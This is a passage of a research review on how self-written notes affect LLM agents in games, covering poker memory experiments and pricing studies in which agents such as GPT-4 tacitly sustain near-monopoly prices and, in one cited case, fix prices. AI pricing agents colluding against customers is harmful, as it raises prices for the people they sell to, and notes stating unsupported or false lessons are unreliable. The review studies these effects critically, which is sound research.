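Averaged over models, tasks and editing methods, workflow designs, which make an update call on every turn, passed 69 per cent of runs, compared with 41 per cent for autonomous designs, which let the model decide whether to update. Replacing the notes completely, the crudest editing method, had the highest average pass rate in both groups. The notes usually stayed under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the hidden reasoning. For GPT-OSS 120B in Hangman, splitting the conversation after two, six or eight turns instead of four made little difference.

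The retrieval systems failed because of what they stored. In sample runs, Mem0 had saved entries such as the user's wish to guess the letter H, while a workflow agent's notes contained the secret word "puzzle". The workflow's update prompt has a place for the model's private reasoning from the current turn, where the model chooses the word. If an update call received only the public events, as in the basic update loop, the model could not save a secret or plan it had formed while choosing its move, and could only invent one afterwards.

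The pass rates do not measure memory alone. Qwen3 32B passed at most 20 per cent of runs in the illness task under any design, mainly because it tended to name the illness in the conversation. GPT-OSS 120B chose "planet" as its Hangman word and sarcoidosis as its illness far more often than chance would suggest. An agent with such strong preferences can choose the same secret in several copies of a conversation without having stored it, which may explain part of the model's 26 per cent pass rate in the illness task with no private memory.

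## Poker experiments with notes switched on and off

Most of these experiments use Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds two private cards and up to five shared cards appear on the table. Before each hand, two players make compulsory bets called blinds. Players bet before any shared cards appear, then after the first three (the flop), the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river). A player can fold (give up the hand), match the current bet, or raise it. If everyone else folds, the remaining player takes the pot without showing any cards, so a player with weak cards can still win by bluffing.

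Poker is zero-sum, so the players as a group gain nothing by cooperating. With two players, an equilibrium strategy never loses on average, but it doesn't fully exploit an opponent's bad habits. Notes could help an agent exploit them. If an agent has recorded that an opponent usually folds to a raise on the turn, it can bluff there more often. Luck makes any such gain hard to measure, because a player who improves can still lose for many hands.

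### Three copies of Claude at one table

Lin and Hou ran 20 sessions of up to 100 hands, each with three Claude Sonnet 4 agents. Every agent started with 10,000 chips, and the blinds stayed at 50 and 100. In half the sessions, each agent had a private file that it could read and rewrite between hands. In the other half, the instructions forbade the agents to create or open files.

The experimenters also varied the advice in the prompt. Some agents received guidance on which hands to play, how to use their position at the table and how to compare the price of a call with the chance of winning. The others were told only to play poker and track their opponents. The experimenters ran five sessions for each of the four combinations of notes and advice, and all three agents in a session played under the same conditions.

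| | Notes and advice | Notes only | Advice only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of opponent models (0 to 5) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model | 18.2% | 11.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Hands with a simple bluff | 25.0% | 16.4% | 14.0% | 19.8% |
| Opening moves that match a standard chart | 67% | 68% | 79% | 78% |
| Bets and raises per call | 2.78 | 4.03 | 2.65 | 2.01 |
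| Chips between richest and poorest player | 45,246 | 38,104 | 22,535 | 21,891 |

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for agents to develop behaviour resembling theory of mind, the ability to model what others believe and intend.

### How the notes developed

Lin and Hou's scale runs from nothing about a specific opponent (level 0) to how the opponent sees the agent (level 5). Agents with files usually began by noting traits such as "tight-passive" (level 2) within the first seven hands (a tight player plays few hands). They added conditional predictions (level 3) between hands 8 and 15. In many cases they reached level 5 between hands 14 and 20, with notes such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through".

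Claude Sonnet 4 graded 2,950 saved versions of the files, choosing the lower level when a note fell between two levels. GPT-4o regraded a sample of 127, giving the same level in 79.5 per cent of cases and never differing by more than one. A simple program that searched for typical phrases came within one level of Claude's grade 88.4 per cent of the time. The levels therefore reflect recognisable features of the text, but do not measure its accuracy.

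The averages are harder to interpret because the reported maximums conflict. According to Lin and Hou's table, the highest level in every session with notes and advice was 3, but they also report that individual agents frequently reached level 5. Individual agents averaged 3.3 with advice and 3.5 without. Conditional predictions were probably typical, whatever the true maximum.

Strategy advice made no detectable difference to these levels. Lin and Hou say that the agents' models of their opponents emerged without prompting, but the agents without advice were explicitly told to track their opponents.

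### Why agents without files scored zero

Claude graded 2,950 versions of the agents' note files. This is close to the total of about 3,000 that the ten sessions with notes would have produced if the experimenters saved every agent's file after every hand. Agents in the other ten sessions were not allowed to keep files, so they could have scored above zero only by breaking that rule, and an audit found that none had.

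Every session with notes scored higher than every session without them. With five sessions in each group, a complete split in either direction would happen by chance with probability 2/252, or about 0.008, the lowest p-value the test can give. But the agents without files would have scored zero no matter how well they understood their opponents.

These agents still received equivalent game information in their prompts. While choosing a move, one of them could have reasoned that an opponent had folded to its last two raises, but the grading would not have included this. It would be fairer to grade the reasoning behind each move in both groups, or to pause the game and ask every agent to predict an opponent's next action.

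Lin and Hou acknowledge a related problem. One group was invited to write and the other was forbidden to, so the act of writing about opponents might matter more than keeping the text. They suggest adding agents that write reflections but don't keep them, which is close to the private planning tested in other experiments.

The figures for bluffs based on an opponent model have the same weakness. One agent noted that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn". It later raised in three consecutive betting rounds with a nine and a six, and its opponent folded. An agent without notes could bluff for the same reason, but Lin and Hou describe no way of finding an opponent model outside the files, so its bluff would look like a simple one, made regardless of the opponent.

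Notes had no consistent effect on how often agents made simple bluffs. Agents with strategy advice made them in 25.0 per cent of hands with notes and 14.0 per cent without. For agents without advice, the figures were 16.4 per cent with notes and 19.8 per cent without.

### What changed in the play

The comparison with a standard chart is better evidence, because it uses the agents' moves and not their notes. Under the chart, a player in the first round of betting raises with the best 15 per cent of starting hands from early positions and the best 25 per cent from late ones, and folds everything else. Agents with notes followed the chart less often than agents without notes, by 12 percentage points if they had strategy advice and by 10 if they didn't. All four groups voluntarily entered 35 or 36 per cent of hands, so agents with notes did not simply play more hands. Having a notes file, or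 the instructions that came with it, appears to have changed how they played.

It is not clear that they played better. Lin and Hou describe the chart as optimal play in their abstract, but in their methods section they call it a conservative norm and note that the best three-player strategy enters 45 to 55 per cent of hands, so departing from the chart could win or lose chips. Notes also doubled the number of bets and raises per call among agents without advice, from 2.01 to 4.03, but hardly changed it among agents with advice. Lin and Hou suggest that the agents without advice had correctly noticed that aggression worked but did not know when to hold back.

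The experimenters also tested whether particular notes changed behaviour. For 43 pairs of an agent and an opponent, they compared the agent's play before and after it first wrote a note describing that opponent. Their measure combined how often the agent raised, how much it bet and how often it folded to a raise. This measure shifted by 0.51 on average. For comparison, they split the sessions of agents without notes at an arbitrary hand and found an average shift of 0.27. The estimated effect was large, but a rank-based test did not find it significant (p = 0.26).

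The timing of the notes may explain some of the difference. Agents often described an opponent within the first seven hands, so the "before" rates may come from very few hands and vary widely by chance. This would exaggerate the shift unless the arbitrary splits came equally early.

The agents' descriptions of their opponents were not very accurate. Lin and Hou checked 56 of them against what the opponents did, and 31 (55.4 per cent) had the right direction, such as calling a player aggressive who raised more than the table average. This was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.50). However, agents used stronger words for opponents whose behaviour was further from the average (correlation 0.36), so they may have noticed who was unusual without reliably identifying how. All three agents ran the same model, so there may have been few lasting differences to find.

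The chip totals can't show whether notes improved play. In each session either all three agents had notes or none did, so any advantage would have been available to everyone at the table. The gap between the richest and poorest player measures only how concentrated the chips became. The reported gaps also look wrong. Three stacks of 10,000 chips make 30,000, so the gap cannot exceed that unless players buy more chips. Lin and Hou report average gaps of 45,246 and 38,104 but mention no such purchases.

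### Inherited notes in Poker Arena

Singla and colleagues measured winnings directly. Their platform, Poker Arena, seats up to seven agents at a table, each run by a different model and starting a session with 1,000 chips. It stores information in three layers:

| Layer | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Context for the current hand | Cards, bets, the agent's earlier reasoning in the hand, and its notes | One decision, after which the program rebuilds it |
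| Session notes | Text that the agent writes, up to 16,000 characters | One session |
| Lifetime store | Material from the final notes of each session | All later sessions |

After each hand, an update call shows the model its notes and a summary of the hand, and the model either rewrites the notes in full or leaves them unchanged. The summary replaces opponents' names with aliases such as "Player 4" so that an agent cannot use prior knowledge of a rival model. Before every move, the prompt shows how often each opponent has entered hands and raised during the session, and how aggressively it has bet, so even an agent with empty notes has a basic profile of each opponent.

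In the main tournament, seven models played 50 sessions of 20 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most chips, 15,730. All seven models could keep notes, so the result does not measure the effect of notes.

One hand does show a model using a note. Claude held the ace and queen of hearts and had noted that Player 4, run by Grok 4, folded when reraised. Claude reraised, Grok folded, and Claude went on to win the pot. Claude might have reraised even without the note. Singla and colleagues add that Claude had built the note up over earlier sessions, which conflicts with their statement that every tournament session began with empty notes.

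To isolate the effect of old notes, Singla and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each played ten sessions of ten hands that were seeded, meaning their notes began with a summary from an earlier tournament, and ten sessions that began with empty notes. The cards were the same in both conditions. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the session results listed in the paper.

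| Model | Chips per session, inherited notes | Chips per session, empty notes | Difference | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | −36 to +266 | 0.120 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | −244 to +25 | 0.099 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | −93 to +8 | 0.087 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Almost half of Kimi's total loss from inherited notes comes from a single session, in which Kimi won 475 chips with empty notes and lost 25 with inherited ones. If the true effects were as large as these estimates, an experiment would need roughly 25 to 30 pairs of sessions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting each one.

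Claude's results varied less with inherited notes than with empty notes, which the average doesn't show. With inherited notes, it lost between 35 and 80 chips in every session. With empty notes, its results ranged from a loss of 80 to a gain of 135. The inherited notes may have made Claude more cautious, since a player who folds nearly every hand and loses little beyond the blinds might have similar results.

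These results use the main text's labels for the two conditions, which match the paper's definition of the platform's settings. The appendix reverses the labels. If the appendix is right, inherited notes lowered GPT-5.4's result by 114.6 chips per session and raised Kimi's by 109.4 and Claude's by 42.5. The word "seed" may have caused the confusion, because it can also mean the number that fixes the order of the cards, and both conditions used the same set of those numbers.

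The labels also affect what the experiment tested. In the main text's version, agents in both conditions could write notes after each hand, and only their starting notes differed. In the appendix's version, the full memory mechanism was on in only one condition, so the experiment would have tested the effect of having notes at all. The main text's version is more likely because it agrees with the definitions, but the uncertainty is another reason not to rely on the direction of the results.

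It is also unclear whether the three models played at the same table. If they did, their results would not be independent, because chips that GPT-5.4 won could have come from Kimi. The appendix describes a separate run for each model and condition, which suggests that each model faced other opponents, but elsewhere the paper describes the ablation as seating all three models. Even if they shared a table, there must have been other players. In the first session with inherited notes, Claude lost 45 chips, GPT-5.4 won 40 and Kimi won 100, for a combined gain of 95 chips that other players must have lost.

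### Having notes and inheriting them

Lin and Hou report a dramatic effect of notes and Singla and colleagues report no reliable effect, but the two studies measured different things. Lin and Hou compared agents that could keep notes with agents that could not, and looked mainly at what the notes contained and how the agents played. In Poker Arena, agents in both conditions could keep notes, and the experiment measured how many chips they gained by starting with old notes. An agent might benefit greatly from its own notes on its current opponents but not at all from notes on earlier opponents.

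The Poker Arena sessions lasted ten hands, which should have favoured agents with inherited notes. Lin and Hou's agents typically needed 8 to 15 hands to write conditional predictions about their opponents, so an agent that started without notes had little time to catch up. But inherited notes can be wrong or out of date, and ten hands also leave little time to discover that.

Singla and colleagues suggest that the models differed because GPT-5.4 used the inherited summary as a starting point, while Kimi trusted it too much and responded too little to its current opponents. Chip totals cannot confirm this explanation, and testing it would require checking whether Kimi kept acting on inherited descriptions after its opponents' moves had contradicted them.

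Inherited notes may be more useful when they are about the game rather than particular opponents. Lessons about the rules or sound play remain valid when the opponent changes, unlike a note that Player 4 folds too often. In *MEMO* (2026), GPT-4o-mini played against copies of itself and stored general principles and useful sequences of moves in a memory bank. Its average win rate across five games, including a simple form of poker called Kuhn poker, was 34.2 per cent with the memory bank and 23.8 per cent with prompt optimisation alone.

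### Winnings with and without notes

*From Player to Master* most directly tests whether notes help an agent win chips at poker. It uses a two-player form of Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Each game consists of two hands with the same cards, and the players swap seats for the second. This removes much of the luck, because each player gets both the good and the bad cards. An agent plays five games in a row against the same opponent. After each game, a separate model call can rewrite the agent's notes, which are limited to 512 tokens.

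The opponents are copies of Qwen2.5-14B instructed to follow strategies with exploitable habits. One plays passively at first, then raises aggressively on the turn with any pair or a chance of a straight or flush. Another bluffs on the river whenever the shared cards make a straight or flush possible. The table shows the average chips won per game with Qwen2.5-14B as the player and with the larger Qwen3-235B.

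| What the player receives from earlier games | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.36 | −1.46 |
| The full transcript | −1.22 | −1.45 |
| Notes by Qwen2.5-14B | −0.23 | −0.29 |
| Notes by DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.78 | −0.60 |
| Notes by Gemini 3.0 Flash | −1.26 | +1.16 |
| Notes by Qwen2.5-14B after training for this task | +2.03 | +1.31 |

In the closest match to an agent with self-written notes, Qwen2.5-14B played with notes written by the same untrained model. It lost about 1.1 fewer chips per game than it did without notes and 1.0 fewer than it did with the transcript. The comparison with the transcript matters more because both agents had information about the earlier games. Even with notes, the agent lost chips on average to opponents designed to be beatable.

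The paper gives no margins of error for these averages. In one example, three consecutive games ended with −7, −3 and +32 chips. If results typically vary by 10 chips from game to game, an average over 64 runs of five games has a standard error of about 0.6, and a difference of 1.1 chips between two such averages could be due to chance. Using the same cards in every condition would reduce this uncertainty by an unknown amount. The trained note-writer's advantage of 3.4 chips over no notes is much less likely to be due to chance.

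The training rewarded each set of notes according to how many chips the player won in the next game. The model that played stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the notes. Their format also mattered, since training the same model to write free-form notes, without separate parts for hypotheses and strategy, produced an average gain of only 1.04 chips.

A model can have an accurate description of its opponent in its notes and still fail to work out how to use it. When the experimenters gave Qwen2.5-14B an exact description of its opponent's strategy, it lost 0.48 chips per game, but when experienced human players turned that description into a plan, it won 1.08 chips per game. On Lin and Hou's scale, this is roughly the step from a prediction at level 3 to a plan at level 4.

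Useful advice can also rest on weak evidence. In the printed example, the trained model wrote in its notes that the opponent raised too much and that the player should not fold to those raises. After the next game, the model changed the pattern's status from "Verified" to "Confirmed" but still cited the same single hand. The player had just won 32 chips, so the advice seemed to work, but the win did not prove that the opponent raised too much.

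Notes from an untrained model do not help in every game. In six-round rock-paper-scissors matches, notes by Qwen2.5-14B lowered the same model's average margin from 0.43 rounds to 0.21, although the full transcript lowered it further, to 0.02. The opponents in both games had fixed habits that notes could describe. In poker, the trained note-writer's average fell from 2.03 to 1.25 chips when the opponent kept notes too.

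*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) evaluated play by comparing individual moves with an equilibrium strategy instead of counting chips. It tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five games, including Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc poker. The models played without memory, with a one-line running summary, or with the summary and a transcript of recent hands. The models may not have written the summaries themselves, so the experiment tests the value of a record more than that of self-written notes.

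The record often changed how the models played. Without memory, OLMo-2-13B always made the same move in Kuhn poker when it had the same options, whatever its card. With the summary and transcript, the share of such fixed decisions fell from 100 to 29 per cent. For Mistral Nemo in Leduc poker, it fell from 100 to 17 per cent. With the summary alone, both shares stayed at 100 per cent.

More varied play was not consistently better. Kingston and colleagues calculated how much worse each move was than the best one and compared the result with random play. The table shows how many of 20 combinations of game and opponent had a worse average than random play.

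| Model | No memory | Summary | Summary and recent hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Kingston and colleagues also looked for signs that models with memory came closer to the best reply as a session went on, and found no clear improvement in any game. Some of the changes in play may not have come from the remembered hands, since any longer prompt might stop a model from repeating a fixed response. They did not run a control with irrelevant text of the same length. When they allowed a little randomness in the models' replies, memory reduced fixed play in only 4 of the 15 combinations of model and game, compared with 9 without the randomness.

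## Pricing experiments that read and rewrite the notes

The poker experiments changed whether agents had notes, or which notes they started with, and compared play over many hands. A more direct test is to stop a game partway, rewrite the notes, leave the record of past moves unchanged and look at the next move. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer did this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* with agents that set prices for competing firms, and called the method implantation.

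### The pricing game

Two firms each sell one product, and an agent sets each firm's price once per period for 300 periods. Each unit costs 1 to make. Most customers choose the cheaper product, some stay with the dearer one, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

units and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. In some runs the experimenters multiplied all prices and costs by 3.2 or 10, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers. The prices below are divided by that factor.

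Two benchmarks help to interpret the results. The competitive price, 1.47, is what both firms charge in the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The monopoly price, 1.92, gives the two firms the highest combined profit. If these were the only prices allowed, the formula would make the game a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **You charge 1.92** | 33.7 for you, 33.7 for the rival | 11.8 for you, 36.6 for the rival |
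| **You charge 1.47** | 36.6 for you, 11.8 for the rival | 22.2 for you, 22.2 for the rival |

A firm free to choose any price would earn even more, 41.0, by charging about 1.66 against a rival at 1.92. If a price cut leads both firms to charge the competitive price forever, cutting does not pay as long as the discount factor d is at least 0.39. Patient agents could therefore keep prices at the monopoly level without any agreement, at their customers' expense.

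The agents do not know the demand formula. Each period's prompt gives an agent its production cost, a price above which nobody will buy, and a table of the last 100 periods with both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It also contains two files of notes, PLANS.txt for pricing strategies to test next and INSIGHTS.txt for lessons. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which reuses this design, describes PLANS.txt as forward-looking and INSIGHTS.txt as backward-looking.

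The model replies with its observations, new plans, new insights and a price, in that order, so it writes the plans before it chooses the price. The new text overwrites the old. Nobody tells the agents that their rival is also a program, and they cannot send each other messages, unlike the agents that fixed prices in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business.

The notes do not always follow from the record. In an example from period 10, an agent wrote in its insights that the best price was 0.25 to 0.50 below the rival's, though it had never tried a gap of that size. In its two most profitable periods it had undercut the rival by 0.75 and 0.60, but the rival was then charging 2.50 and 2.25. By period 9 both firms charged 1.80 and the agent earned 32.7. According to the demand formula, a price 0.25 lower would have earned 35.9 and a price 0.50 lower only 25.1, so much of the recommended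 range would have reduced its profit. Early trials in 2023 produced worse notes. A 2025 talk on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* shows GPT-4 breaking off an insight mid-word to write a made-up error message.

### Two prompts and two kinds of plan

In the main experiment, Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the opening instructions. Both tell the agent to put long-run profit first and to explore many strategies. The cautious prompt adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The exploratory prompt instead invites risky or aggressive tests and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". GPT-4 played 21 games under each prompt in December 2023 and January 2024, with both firms using the same prompt.

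Over the last 50 periods, prices were typically above the competitive level under both prompts. They averaged 1.69 under the exploratory prompt. Under the cautious prompt they were substantially higher, exceeding even the monopoly price in some runs, and total profits came close to the monopoly maximum. Only the exploratory prompt includes the fact that a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more, but agents with the cautious prompt knew it too. When asked whether it was true, agents with either prompt said yes in 20 out of 20 trials.

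The two prompts also produced different notes. Fish and colleagues split the plans from all 42 games into 88,419 sentences, about half from each prompt. They used an embedding model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings lay close together, and a standard algorithm to group the sentences into 20 clusters. GPT-4o then summarised each cluster in four words, based on the ten sentences nearest its centre.

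Agents with the exploratory prompt wrote more about testing and undercutting, and the cluster most typical of that prompt was "Continue undercutting competitor's price". Agents with the cautious prompt wrote more about holding prices and reacting to the competitor, and the cluster most typical of that prompt was about keeping prices within a profitable range.

Some of the clusters do not represent distinct, usable strategies. Two contain much the same advice, to stay within a range that has worked, but the printed examples all have prices below $7 in one cluster and $14 or more in the other. The algorithm seems to have separated them by currency scale. Another cluster is about reducing production costs, which the agent cannot do, and includes advice to coordinate with a production team that does not exist in the game.

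Fish and colleagues were particularly interested in price wars, because a firm that expects retaliation has a reason not to cut its price. Only 239 sentences, about one in 370, mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and 60 per cent of those came from the cautious prompt. The program that sorted them classified all 14 test sentences correctly, but eight of those had also been used to define the two categories.

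The agents' prices also showed some retaliation. Under the cautious prompt, a 10-cent price cut by the rival was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the agent in the next period. Under the exploratory prompt, the response was about 0.2 cents and not clearly different from zero. Agents with the cautious prompt also changed their own prices less from one period to the next, so their responses lasted longer.

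Agents that wrote more about price wars did not always set higher prices. In a further 12 games, Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the exploratory prompt telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as those under the original exploratory prompt, yet the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original. Impatience should make agents more willing to undercut, which may have offset the effect of their greater concern about price wars, but counting phrases in the notes cannot show whether it did.

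### Implantation, step by step

Implantation tests the effect of a plan by putting it into games in which the agent had written something else. For price wars, Fish and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. From the plans written under the cautious prompt, they took the three self-contained sentences closest in meaning to avoiding a price war. One begins "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war".
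2. They returned a finished game to the moment before one of periods 2 to 13, with the market history exactly as it had been.
3. They replaced one agent's plans with one of the sentences and emptied its insights file, in case the insights contradicted the new plan.
4. They ran that agent's call again and recorded the price it set.
5. They compared this price with the one the agent had set in the same period of the original game.

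Three sentences, 42 games, two agents per game and 12 periods gave 3,024 cases. The experimenters then repeated the procedure with four sentences about undercutting, two from each prompt, for 4,032 cases. One of the four sentences proposes "setting my price slightly lower than the competitor's". The table shows the average change in price.

| Implanted plan | All games | Cautious prompt | Exploratory prompt |
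|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Difference between the two plans | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

Fish and colleagues put each overall effect at about 5 per cent of the markup a monopolist would add to cost. With a monopoly price of 1.92 and a cost of 1, each effect is closer to 4 per cent of that markup. Each effect, which came from one sentence in one period, is also about a twelfth of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices.

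The two sets of cases started from the same 1,008 situations and lost the same notes, yet prices rose in one set and fell in the other. The difference of 0.077 must therefore come from the content of the new plans, not from erasing the old notes. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 used its notes when it set prices, rather than merely writing them as commentary.

The effects also depended on the prompt. A sentence about price wars raised prices more under the exploratory prompt, and a sentence about undercutting lowered them more under the cautious prompt. Fish and colleagues infer that each prompt already inclines agents towards one of these ideas, so a note repeating it adds less. On this view, the cautious prompt makes agents wary of price wars even when their plans do not mention them.

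Another possibility, suggested by the last row of the table, is that part of each prompt's influence passed through the agents' own notes. The difference between the two plans was similar under both prompts, at 0.070 and 0.083. If the two kinds of sentence push prices equally hard in opposite directions, the midpoint between their effects estimates the effect of removing the old notes. That midpoint is −0.015 under the cautious prompt and +0.017 under the exploratory prompt, so the old notes would have been keeping prices slightly higher in the first case and slightly lower in the second. Rerunning the same periods with both files empty would test this, but the implantation experiment did not include that arm.

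### What the implanted sentences leave open

The sentences about price wars contain both a reason and an instruction. An agent that reads "avoid drastic drops in our price" may keep its price up simply to follow the instruction, whether or not it expects retaliation. A further experiment could separate the two effects by implanting the instruction without the words "price war", or the warning without any advice about prices. The existing experiment shows that agents act on plans of this kind. It gives weaker support to the conclusion that concern about price wars keeps prices high in ordinary play, where fewer than 0.3 per cent of sentences mention them.

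The restriction to periods 2 to 13 matters because the agent then has only one to 12 periods of market data. By period 101 it has 100, and a single sentence might influence it less. It might just as easily trust its plan more by then, since the plan could summarize many tests. These data provide no evidence for or against either possibility.

The comparison also covers only the price in the period when the sentence was implanted. The agent rewrites both files in the same reply, so the sentence could disappear immediately or survive in some form for many periods. The competitor could match a higher price, which would make the effect grow, or undercut it. Fish and colleagues did not report how the altered games would have continued, so the result does not show how much notes contribute to prices at the end of 300 periods.

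The p-values, below 0.0001 for both overall effects, probably overstate the precision of the estimates. Each original price served as the comparison for three or four reruns, and the 24 situations from one game share much of their history. A test that treats every case as independent ignores these connections. They are unlikely to explain why prices moved in opposite directions, but they make the differences between prompts less certain.

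### A single seller without notes

Fish and colleagues did remove the notes in a simpler game with one seller and no competitor. GPT-4 had to find the price that earned the most, and the experimenters counted a run as successful if its prices settled within 5 per cent of that price in periods 201 to 300. They ran 12 games in each of four conditions:

| Notes shown in the next period | Runs that settled at the best price |
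|---|---|
| Plans and insights | 12 of 12 |
| Plans only | 12 of 12 |
| Insights only | 11 of 12 |
| Neither | 6 of 12 |

The agents in all four conditions wrote plans and insights before setting a price, and the program then erased the text where the condition required it. Having every agent write avoids a problem in Lin and Hou's poker experiment, where only one group could write about its opponents. The agents also kept their 100-period table of prices and profits, so the comparison measures what stored notes add to a long transcript. With 12 runs per condition, a gap as large as 12 runs versus six would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time.

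Either file alone worked almost as well as both. A seller searching for the best price needs to know which prices it has tried and which to try next, and an agent could record this in either file. Without notes, the agent had to work out from the table on each call whether it was still searching or had finished.

This is some of the clearest evidence that keeping notes can improve an agent's decisions over many rounds, but the seller had no opponent to understand, reward or punish. The two-firm game was not run without notes, so it is unknown whether the agents would have reached high prices anyway, or whether their notes raised or lowered the final prices. Better notes could also help an agent undercut more profitably, which would lower prices.

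### Newer models and what their notes contain

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the two-firm game with GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. They ran 21 games with the cautious prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, both between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Each firm earned 27.2 per period on average, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. So high prices do not depend on the weaknesses of a model from 2023. The effect of implanted notes might still depend on them, but this is untested because Fish and colleagues did not repeat the implantation or the single-seller test with GPT-5.2. A model that reasons at length before each move may rely less on an old plan or follow it more consistently.

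Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran the two-firm game with DeepSeek-V3.1 and kept the prompts and notes unchanged. The cautious prompt again led to higher prices, but at a lower level. Under this prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 per cent under the exploratory prompt. The plans contained 1,610 sentences about price wars, nearly seven times as many as GPT-4's. Garra's percentages imply that roughly 860 were about avoiding a price war and 750 about starting one, whereas GPT-4 had written only 18 about starting one. Most of the sentences about avoiding price wars came from the cautious prompt, and most of those about starting them came from the exploratory prompt. Garra did not attempt implantation because of the cost of the additional runs.

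One of Garra's other experiments shows that prices can change without an explanation in the notes. A hidden regulator deducted a penalty from the profits of firms that kept prices above the competitive level, and the agents saw only the reduced profits. In seven games with the cautious prompt, the average price was 1.51, compared with 1.73 without the regulator. Garra searched the plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that the agents had recognised the penalty. They could respond to lower profits without knowing the cause, so a reader of their notes would have missed the cause too.

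Instructions can also discourage high prices directly. Garra found that a warning about monitoring lowered prices under the cautious prompt but left most runs above the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also tested a simple instruction to avoid collusion. These experiments change what the designer tells the agent, so they don't show what the agent's own notes contribute.

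The vocabulary of notes is a poor guide to prices across different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four firms in a market for 200 periods and gave their agents a 20-period table, plus a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. The agents used the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each allowed. The results table shows how much of the possible gain from monopoly pricing each model captured when it ran all four firms, alongside the share of its notes that contained certain terms. The word counts cover all of Lee's markets, including those that mixed models.

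| Model | Share of monopoly gain | "Price war" | "Undercut" | "Collude" or "collusion" | "Stable" or "stability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 3.9% | 13.4% | 20.8% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 25.6% | 13.5% | 23.2% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 52.8% | 67.9% | 33.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 4.4% | 34.0% | 0.1% | 29.0% |

DeepSeek's agents wrote about collusion most often but captured much less of the monopoly gain than Claude's or Gemini's. Claude's agents captured the most and hardly mentioned price wars. Concern about price wars may matter for GPT-4 without being the usual way models sustain high prices. Agents may write about price wars mainly when they are in one. GPT-5 nano's figure was negative because its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because of fierce competition.

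In four of the 20 markets run entirely by Gemini, all four firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Their notes called this a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave. Yet each firm was earning about 0.03 per period, less than half of what it would have earned at the competitive price. By Lee's demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.54. The agents' claim about incentives was false, but because they held their prices, they never saw the evidence that would have corrected it. Lee treats the notes as descriptions and did not vary them, so it is unclear whether the claim kept prices at 3.00 or only rationalised them.

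### Deleting notes before a new opponent

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, removed old notes but kept the record of prices. Their agents, run by GPT-5 mini, first built a history against one of three partners: a copy of themselves, a tit-for-tat player, or a program trained by Q-learning (a trial-and-error method for learning which action pays best in each situation). The experimenters then deleted the agents' plans and insights, because these referred to the old partner, and matched the agents with new opponents. The agents could write new notes during the new game. Some also received an instruction, for example to predict the opponent's strategy and choose the best response to it.

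Two kinds of agent earned close to the monopoly profit against their own kind and against each other. One had played against tit-for-tat and was told to predict its opponent. The other had played against the Q-learning program and received no instruction. Against some opponents, the first kind could restore high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly trying a high price. An agent with neither a history nor an instruction usually charged the competitive price, unless the game happened to start at high prices.

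Collusion could therefore carry over to a new opponent without the old notes. A record of prices was sometimes enough, which is also the idea behind experiments that replace an agent's visible transcript with records of cooperation. But the record alone did not determine the outcome, since agents with the Q-learning history were among the less collusive when they were told to protect themselves against opponents that might exploit them.

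No group kept its old notes, so the experiment cannot show whether keeping them would have helped. A plan written for a tit-for-tat opponent might have made the agent slow to notice that a new opponent behaved differently, or it might have preserved a useful lesson about restoring cooperation.

Agents with no history set competitive prices, which also conflicts with the results of Fish and colleagues. Luo and colleagues could not repeat the original experiment because the older models were no longer available. Their agents chose among only four prices, played for 50 periods, and used a smaller model than the GPT-5.2 that later set high prices in the 300-period game. Any of these differences could have affected the prices.

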